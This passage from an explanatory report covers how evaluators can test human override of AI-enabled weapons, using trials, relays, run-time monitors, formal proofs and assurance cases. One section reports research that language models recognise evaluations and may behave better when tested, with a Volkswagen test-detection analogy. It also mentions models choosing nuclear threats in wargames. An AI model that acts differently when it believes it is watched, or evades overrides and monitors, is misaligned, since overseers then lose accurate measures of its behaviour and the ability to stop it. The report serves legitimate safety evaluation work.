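The percentages also lack a clear point of comparison. Rivera and colleagues write that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their questions. If experienced officers chose a nuclear threat in 15% of the same cases, a model's 15% would mean something quite different than if they never did.

The largest gap is between these simulations and the systems that armed forces use. "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions," Payne writes, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of such decisions. A model in a headquarters would more likely summarise reports or draft options, with its own documents, tools and human reviewers. Jensen and colleagues say anyone who deploys such a system should test it separately. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* defends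 the simulations as a way for analysts to try out ideas about deterrence across many scenarios without handing decisions to machines.

An evaluator can use these experiments, much like adaptive stress testing, to choose what to try, such as a deadline, a different country or a supervisor's refusal. The evaluator can then put the fielded program through the same situations with its real prompt and reviewers. The experiments' percentages shouldn't go into a calculation of override reliability, because only Xu and colleagues' experiments count failed overrides, and nobody knows how often the scenarios would arise.

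### When a model recognises the test

Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences, and didn't tell them that they were in a simulation. But the countries were named after colours, so a capable model might have worked out that it was in one. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in use, or just differently.

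*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Models read a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and estimated how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models were better at spotting tests that required them to carry out tasks than tests that involved only chat, which is a problem for anyone testing a system that acts.

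Models also sometimes say, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model did so in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

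The 83% measures how well a model can recognise a test when asked, and the 13% measures how often it says unprompted that it is being tested. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Neither figure is the share of tests in which awareness changed the model's behaviour.

An observer who sees only outputs can't correct for this. Suppose a model disobeys an order to stop in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The observer will see it disobey in 1% of trials and underestimate the danger by a factor of five. If it obeys in all 299 trials, it will have failed to recognise only about 60 of them as tests, so the upper bound on its rate of disobedience in real cases is about 5% instead of 1%. The observer can't calculate this without knowing the 80%. Observers who can read the model's written reasoning can at least count the trials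 in which it mentioned a test, and those with access to its weights can try suppressing its suspicion that it is being tested, as Anthropic did.

Even simple software can behave differently in a test. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where the software didn't detect a test. A supplier could similarly write the battery's software to detect the dummy load in the firing circuit and behave differently.

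### Unannounced trials, replay and silent running

In an unannounced trial, the evaluator slips a fault into routine work without warning the crew or giving the software any sign of a test. This is fairly easy with a program that recommends targets, because the evaluator can add a few false reports to the hundreds it processes each day and intercept any resulting recommendation before it becomes an order. If reviewers miss 2% of the wrong recommendations in announced trials and 6% in unannounced ones, the announced trials were too easy, and the difference gives an estimate of how much.

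An unannounced trial at a missile battery has to wait until the crew can disconnect the launchers. At a nuclear warning centre, even that precaution may not be enough, because the test could start a real crisis. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American Air Defense Command, and officers saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews went on alert and fighters took off before the officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack.

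Replay avoids that danger because it can take place in a laboratory. The evaluator feeds recordings of real radar tracks, radio traffic and intelligence reports into the system. The recordings contain clutter and contradictions that nobody would think to invent, and they don't look like a test. Replaying the 1983 satellite data would show whether a new warning program also mistakes sunlight for a missile launch. The developers must not have used these recordings already, or the program may have learned the answer.

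A recording can't react to decisions made during a test, though. If the battery cancels an engagement that the original crew allowed, the rest of the recording still shows what happened after the crew allowed it. The results are reliable only up to the first decision that differs from the crew's, and after that the evaluator needs a simulator again. There are also few recordings of crises, and they show past enemies with old equipment.

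In silent running, the new system processes live data alongside a human crew, but its outputs go only into a sealed log. The crew make the real decisions without seeing the system's. The evaluator later reviews every case in which the system would have fired and the crew didn't, or the reverse. Because the crew aren't always right, independent experts should judge these cases without knowing which decision was the system's. They should also check a sample of the cases in which the two agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

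Silent running is the best of these methods for measuring how often the software makes mistakes in ordinary service, but it provides much weaker evidence about overrides. If a battery misclassifies a friendly aircraft once every two years, 20 batteries running silently for a year will produce about ten cases. Even if the crews made the right decision in all ten, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 26%. The crews also wouldn't have had to overrule the machine, because they never saw its label. A silent run in peacetime also leaves out wartime conditions, and it can miss faults that appear only in rare circumstances. Soviet officers could have run the satellite warning system silently for months and still missed the fault if the sun, the clouds and the satellite didn't line up in that time.

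The evaluator can use the results of silent running to improve the simulations. If the logs from 20 batteries show how often the radio link drops out, the evaluator can use that figure instead of a guess in the importance-sampling calculation. Logs can't show how often the enemy will jam the link in wartime, because the enemy hasn't decided yet. The evaluator can instead calculate how much jamming the battery can tolerate. In the jamming example, the override fails in 20% of jammed cases, so the battery meets its limit of 1 failure in 100 as long as the enemy jams fewer than 1 override in 20. A commander with good intelligence about the enemy's jammers may be able to judge whether that is realistic.

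## Reaching a verdict and keeping it current

No number of trials will let the evaluator predict what the airfield battery's classification software will do on the first night of a war. The air force can make that matter less by building an override that doesn't depend on the software. The evaluator then has less to prove by trial, because an override made of a few simple parts is easier to analyse than an AI model.

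### A stop that bypasses the AI

Suppose engineers put a relay in the firing circuit, so that no current can reach a missile unless the relay is closed. A spring pulls it open, and only a steady "permit" signal from the operator's console holds it closed. The signal has its own cable and power supply and never passes through the computer that runs the AI. When the operator presses a switch, the signal stops, the relay opens and the launcher can't fire, whatever the software commands. The same happens if the cable is cut.

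A second way to stop also reduces the number of trials. Suppose one press operates both the software's cancel function and the relay, and the machine's part of the override may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. A single channel would need 29,956 trials without a failure. If the two channels fail independently, it's enough for each to fail less than once in 100 demands, because 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. The evaluator tests each to 97.5% confidence so that both limits hold together at 95%. That takes 368 trials per channel without a failure, or 736 in all.

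The saving depends on the two channels failing independently. If 1 failure in 10 has a cause that disables both, such as a flooded cable duct, the pair fails about once in 1,000 demands. An inspector therefore has to look for shared parts, including undisclosed software. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose which elements of a system use AI, so that testers don't overlook "hidden AI".

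A cable can carry the order to stop to a battery that guards an airfield, but a drone needs a radio, and its designers have to decide what it does when it loses the signal. If it stops, an enemy can disable it by jamming the radio, but if it continues, the enemy can use jamming to block the order to stop.

The relay also can't make an operator act. In the worked example, a second channel as good as the first would cut the machine's failures from about 1 in 90 to about 1 in 8,000. The reliability of the whole override would rise only from 93.9% to 95.0%, because the operator would still miss 5 errors in 100. The relay also can't stop an interceptor that has left the launcher, because that requires a receiver and a destruct charge on the interceptor itself. And because the relay can't block launches against one track only, it stops every launch and leaves the airfield undefended until somebody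 closes the relay again.

For software that recommends targets, the equivalent of the relay is a barrier between a recommendation and an order. Wei and Shu propose that the armed force own a separate authorisation layer. The AI model would produce structured advice that no weapon can execute, and only a designated person could turn it into an order. They present the design as a concept and report no experiments. It would prevent a recommendation from becoming an order by itself, but it wouldn't stop a tired officer from approving everything.

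### How test ranges stop a stray missile

American test ranges already rely on a separate stop channel, the flight termination system, which destroys or disables a missile or drone that threatens to leave its safe area. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US military ranges share, requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. Proving that by trial alone would require 2,995 terminations without a failure.

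The ranges don't attempt this. The council considers the requirement met if the system follows the standard's design rules, its components pass their tests, and the complete system passes its checks before flight. Engineers also calculate the system's reliability from that of its parts, over at least one and a half times the planned flight time. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011), in an older rule for commercial launches, set the same figure and required the calculation to include the effects of storage, transport and maintenance. The 0.999 is therefore a prediction, and how far it can be trusted depends on how well the rules cover what can go wrong.

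The main rule is that no single fault may disable the termination system. It normally has two sets of components, each with its own battery and cables, mounted so that one accident won't destroy both. It must work even when other systems on the vehicle have failed. An autonomously piloted vehicle needs a radio link reserved for termination. On a remotely piloted vehicle with an autopilot, the independent termination system takes priority, and the ordinary control system must not be able to override it.

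The council also requires the team to check the entire chain within three days before a flight, with a simulator in place of the explosive initiators, and to repeat the check if anyone has since unplugged a connector. The team tests the radio link again within an hour before launch. The safety officer's display must show that it is still receiving new data, which guards against the frozen screen that the battery's evaluator injected as a fault. Most ranges accept a delay of up to 0.25 seconds between the command and the termination, but the council notes that the officer's reaction time adds to this delay.

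A weapon is much easier to stop on a range than on a battlefield, though. The range assigns the radio frequency, checks its own transmitters for interference and can keep people out of the area below. No enemy tries to block the command. A needless termination loses little more than the test, and a program may accept that risk in writing, but a commander whose airfield is under attack can't accept a false stop as easily.

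### One in a million

The safety design of nuclear weapons is a better precedent than flight termination systems for the claim that a system has no dangerous automation. A nuclear weapon has to do nothing until someone gives the order, whereas a flight termination system has to act when ordered.

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. One came down by parachute. Weaver reports in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, and that only a low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. Such switches were not very dependable, because many ran on a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, and a loose wire could supply the same voltage in a crash.

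In 1968, the Pentagon official Carl Walske set limits on the probability that a malfunction would cause a nuclear detonation before the weapon received its pre-arm signal, which must precede final arming. In normal storage and operation, the limit is 1 in 1,000,000,000 over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, it is 1 in 1,000,000 per accident. The limits don't cover a mistaken decision to use the weapon.

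Accident records couldn't show that a weapon met them. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none with a nuclear detonation. If these were 32 independent trials, the upper bound on the probability of a detonation would be about 9% per accident. Even that bound would make the later weapons look safer than the record supports, because in many early accidents the nuclear material was stored separately. Testing couldn't show it either, because, as Wolfgang points out, it would require far more parts than the laboratories would ever build into weapons.

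Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories therefore changed the design. They first put components in fires and crashes and found that circuit boards melted and made new connections, and that impacts could force switches closed. Their solution has four principles:

- Isolation: a metal barrier keeps stray electrical energy away from the parts needed for a detonation.
- Incompatibility: a switch in the barrier, called a strong link, opens the way only for a complex pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon doesn't store the pattern, and a wrong one locks the switch permanently.
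- Inoperability: a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, called a weak link, fails early in a fire, before the barrier and strong links can give way.
- Independence: several barriers protect the weapon, and no common fault should defeat them together.

Each strong link has to fail less than once in 1,000 times, a rate engineers can support with tests and analysis. Two in series lower the failure rate to 1 in 1,000,000, and in Wolfgang's normal case, a third switch lowers it to 1 in 1,000,000,000. In a fire that could melt both strong links, the claim depends on the weak link failing first.

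Weaver and Wolfgang worked at Sandia, which is responsible for this design, so they are not independent judges of it. Weaver acknowledges that multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently, which is harder to ensure in more complex designs. The limits were also set long before the weapons met them. In 1990, only half of the stockpile had the new design. *Nuclear weapon safety*, which summarises a review panel's findings, adds that some weapons still lacked the data needed for a credible safety analysis.

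### What carries over to AI

Sandia's engineers put a barrier around the dangerous part of the weapon and showed that it would hold against a wide range of outside signals, so they didn't have to predict every crash. An evaluator can likewise treat the battery's AI as an unpredictable source of signals outside the barrier, which here is the relay. The permit signal should come from the console and never exist in the AI's computer, just as the weapon doesn't store its arming pattern.

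The method needs simple parts, barriers that don't share faults, a harmless state to fail into and a design that doesn't change after testing. Unlike the classification model, the relay can meet these conditions. Two AI models that check each other's labels are a poor substitute for two strong links, because models trained on similar data may misclassify the same unusual track.

Another difference is that an enemy who breaks into the battery's network might deliberately imitate the arming pattern, unlike lightning or fire. Engineers can support a figure of "1 in 1,000" for a random electrical fault, but there is no comparable figure for a skilled attacker.

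The larger problem is that the battery's barrier is open much of the time. A nuclear weapon sits for decades without permission to detonate, whereas a battery in automatic mode already has permission to fire. In that mode, the relay does not prevent the software from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile.

### Monitors and proofs

A run-time monitor provides some protection while the barrier is open. Just before each launch, this small program checks that the target is inside the permitted area, the approval has not expired, and no stop order is in force. If any check fails, the monitor opens the relay.

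Some test ranges use an autonomous version of the flight termination system that works this way. It compares the vehicle's tracked position with the mission's safety rules and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks one. The Range Commanders Council requires tests of every rule to show that the unit ends the flight when it should and only then. Two independent organisations have to validate the mission data, because even a monitor that works perfectly will enforce the wrong boundary if its map is wrong.

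A monitor can enforce only limits that it can measure. It can easily check a position or a time, but to check whether a track is a missile, it would have to solve the problem that the AI got wrong. It also needs time to act. If an interceptor travels at 600 metres per second and termination takes 0.25 seconds, the monitor has to give the command while the interceptor is at least 150 metres from the boundary. And if the monitor uses the same faulty position data as the AI, it will miss the AI's mistake.

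Because the monitor is small, engineers may be able to prove that its program obeys a rule in every possible situation. The Department of Defense recommends such formal methods, which use mathematics to analyse a program, as a complement to physical tests. For the battery, the rule might be:

fire ⇒ (approval is valid) and (no stop order is in force)

Whenever the program sends the signal to fire, both conditions on the right must be true. Engineers first build a model of the program. Suppose the model has 4 modes, 3 kinds of approval (none, valid and expired), a stop order that is on or off, a link that is up or down, and 5 launch phases. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 240 states.

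To prove that the program can never break the rule, engineers show that the rule holds when the program starts and that no event can lead from a state that obeys the rule to one that breaks it. With 240 states, a tool called a model checker can try every event in every state. It would try any two events in either order, so it could find a badly timed command like the one that apparently disabled the Fire Scout helicopter's lost-link routine, provided the model included both events.

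The result applies to the real launcher only if the model matches the launcher's program and the processor executes that program correctly. The council's standard requires designers to consider a single flipped bit in memory, a drop in voltage and a processor that jumps to the wrong instruction, any of which could put the real program in a state that the model doesn't contain. The inputs also have to be accurate. If jamming blocks the stop order, the program has no stop order in force, so it can fire without breaking the rule.

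The AI itself is far too complex for this method. If 20 tracks each have six measurements with 100 possible values, there are 10^240 different radar pictures, while the monitor has 240 states. Engineers would also need a mathematical definition of "friendly aircraft" before they could prove that the software always recognises one. For small networks, they can prove narrower claims, for example that slight changes to one recorded track never alter its label.

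### An assurance case for the battery

The evaluator now has several kinds of evidence and needs to show how they fit together in an assurance case, which divides the main claim into branches and states what each branch assumes. The case should also state in advance which findings would defeat a branch. Otherwise, the people writing it will be tempted to explain away bad results.

| Branch | Evidence | Main assumption | Finding that defeats it |
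|---|---|---|---|
| Operators stop wrong engagements in time | Trials with surprise errors | Crews in service are as alert as crews in the trials | Operators do clearly worse in unannounced trials |
| The machine obeys a timely order | Rig tests and fault injection | The rig reproduces the real console and cable | The launcher fires after a timely order, and the cause is a fault that could recur |
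| The relay works without the AI | Wiring inspection, and tests with the AI's computer switched off | The inspectors found every shared part | One fault disables both channels |
| The monitor never permits an unauthorised shot | Formal proof, and trials with a real opportunity to fire | The model matches the installed program | One unauthorised shot, or a state missing from the model |
| The results hold in the expected war | Jamming tests, replay and silent running | The enemy's jamming stays below the stated strength | Intelligence about a stronger jammer |
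| Fielded launchers match the tested one | Hashes and random selection | The inspectors calculated the hashes themselves | A launcher with a different hash |

All six branches have to hold. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is about 74%. The "95% confidence" figure applies to the statistics of particular trials, so using it for the case as a whole would be misleading.

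For the operator branch, the evaluator needs to know why operators would fail as well as how often they succeed. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes drawing the decisions of the person and the AI as two linked loops and marking each point where information passes between them. For each point, analysts ask whether the information could be wrong or unstable, or could take too long to understand, and then trace the causes and effects.

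In their invented example, an AI recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If controllers can't understand its recommendations in time, some will learn to ignore them and others will accept them blindly. On the battery's screen, a label that flickers between "missile" and "aircraft" could cause either reaction, so the evaluator should include flickering labels in the trials. The method lists possible failures but doesn't estimate their probabilities.

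An assurance case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A useful precaution is to pay a separate team to challenge the case and to publish the objections that remain unresolved.

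### A statement an observer could sign

Suppose the supplier improves the display after the battery's poor result in the worked example, and the evaluator tests version 4.3. Every detail below is invented.

> From 2 to 31 March, the undersigned observers watched trials on ten identical copies of the airfield battery, running at the same time. Each copy ran software version 4.3 (hash in Annex A) in automatic mode, with up to twenty tracks on the screen and jamming up to the strength in sealed Annex B. Ninety operators, chosen at random from the duty roster, faced 450 surprise errors in which the software classified a friendly aircraft as hostile. In every case, the launcher held fire within 20 seconds of the first sign of the error. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between each operator's results, the observers count these as about 321 independent trials and conclude at 95% confidence that the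 override fails on fewer than 1 in 100 occasions (upper bound 0.93%). Counting only the first error each operator faced, the upper bound is 3.3%. Operators also needlessly cancelled 12 of 600 engagements of real missiles. The observers recorded no unauthorised shot in 1,800 hours of operation, 180 on each copy. At 95% confidence, the rate of unauthorised shots is below one per 600 hours of a battery's operation, but the observers do not conclude that it is zero. This statement does not cover other modes, stronger jamming, more than twenty tracks, interceptors already in flight, or an attacker inside the battery's network. The observers did not examine the classification model. The statement expires after 12 months, or earlier if any change listed in Annex C occurs.

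The first-error figure looks bad, but buyers should know that the evaluator can't rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100 when operators are surprised.

The observers need a third verdict besides pass and fail. With 321 independent trials, no failures would show that the battery meets its limit. Seven or more would be good evidence that it doesn't, because a battery exactly at the limit would fail that often less than 5% of the time. With one to six failures, the verdict should be "not shown". A supplier might present that as "no evidence that the battery is unreliable", so the air force should decide beforehand that it won't field a battery with this verdict.

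### What ends the verdict

The signed statement describes one version of the battery in March. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, by the researcher Ayeza Areej, explains why this is a particular problem for weapons that keep learning after deployment. Developers can test a static system against known scenarios, but a learning system may behave differently once it has adapted to new data. An enemy can also use camouflage or electronic deception to influence what the system learns.

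The simplest rule is to freeze the model in service. The air force can collect data and use them to train a new version, which has to pass its own tests. If a weapon must learn during operations, its learning should not be able to change the relay, the monitor or their limits. The evaluator would still have to withdraw the operator result, because nobody would have tested how well operators catch the changed model's errors.

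| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New classification model | Operators' ability to notice its errors | Operator trials |
| New abort code, relay or radio | The machine's response | The proof, rig tests, fault injection and some operator trials |
| New sensor or display | What the operator sees, and how quickly | Replay and operator trials |
| New mission or location | The safe states and the mix of tracks | The requirement, then all trials that depend on it |
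| Changed adversary | The assumed jamming and deception | Jamming tests and replay with new data |
| New crews or shorter training | The operators' success rate | A sample of first-error trials |

The separate relay also saves work when the system is updated. A new classification model doesn't change the relay, so the evaluator can keep the relay's test results after checking that the update hasn't connected the two. The operator trials are the expensive part to repeat, but shared simulation tools would lower the cost. CNAS wants the Pentagon to validate these tools and provide them to testers and contractors.

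Test ranges have stricter rules than many software suppliers would like. Under the council's standard, nobody may modify an approved termination system without the ranges' permission, and any change may require new component tests. The manufacturer has to qualify a component again if it moves production or stops making it for more than three years. A component that has passed its tests in one vehicle isn't automatically approved for another, or even for a different place in the same vehicle.

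If a termination system or an identical component behaves unexpectedly in flight, approval for all later flights lapses automatically until the range accepts a written explanation. If the same rule applied to the battery, one unauthorised shot would suspend automatic mode on every launcher with the same software. That would be hard to accept in wartime, so the air force needs a tested fallback, such as a mode that requires approval for each shot. Wei and Shu similarly point out that a system that shuts down whenever its supplier's AI model becomes unavailable may be safe, but it leaves the armed force with nothing to use.

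A single failed override is weaker evidence, since the requirement allows a few. Suppose the air force inserts 200 surprise errors a year into routine exercises and suspends the verdict after six failed overrides in that year. A battery with a failure rate exactly at the 1% limit would have less than a 2% chance of reaching six, while one that had worsened to 5% would have about a 94% chance. The air force should also record needless cancellations and near misses.

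Regular checks keep the relay itself reliable. Its most dangerous fault is that its contacts weld together, which nobody would notice until the operator tried to open it. If a technician tests the relay once a year, a weld stays hidden for six months on average. If welds happen once in ten years on average, the chance that the relay is welded shut when someone needs it is about 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. With a daily test, the chance drops to about 1 in 7,300. The crew could run the test in a few seconds at the start of each day, with the missiles disconnected.

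### Is such a case enough to field the weapon?

The Department of Defense allows the armed services to field autonomous weapons after extensive testing and, unless an exemption applies, a review by senior officials. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Areej takes a position in between, calling for limits on where adaptive weapons can operate, continuous monitoring and reliable ways to deactivate them, but not for a ban.

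Supporters of fielding the battery can point again to mass attacks, in which an airfield without automatic fire could lose many more people than the battery would endanger. A written case also makes the risk visible. Supporters can also cite the nuclear precedent, since Sandia's engineers limited what a bomb could do in an accident without predicting the accident.

That reply works for limits that a relay or monitor can enforce, such as an area or time period. It doesn't help with a choice between a military and a civilian vehicle inside the area, because no simple device can tell them apart. Supporters of a ban also doubt that armed forces will respect a verdict's limits. An air force that is losing a war is unlikely to switch off automatic mode because enemy jamming has exceeded the strength specified in the verdict. Areej adds that if an adaptive weapon hits a civilian vehicle, it may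 be hard to say whether the commander, operator, developer or certifying authority was responsible.

The two sides disagree partly about what "unpredictable" means. If it means that nobody can foresee a weapon's individual decisions, a ban on unpredictable weapons would cover almost every weapon that uses machine learning to choose targets. If a weapon counts as predictable as long as its effects stay within tested limits, an assurance case is the natural way to show whether they do, and a ban would need evaluators as much as a permit would.

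For some weapons, the evaluator doesn't need to settle that dispute. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Areej, it carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it was fully autonomous. If they were right, nobody could have stopped it after launch, and an evaluator could reject any claim of human override by inspecting the drone, without running trials.
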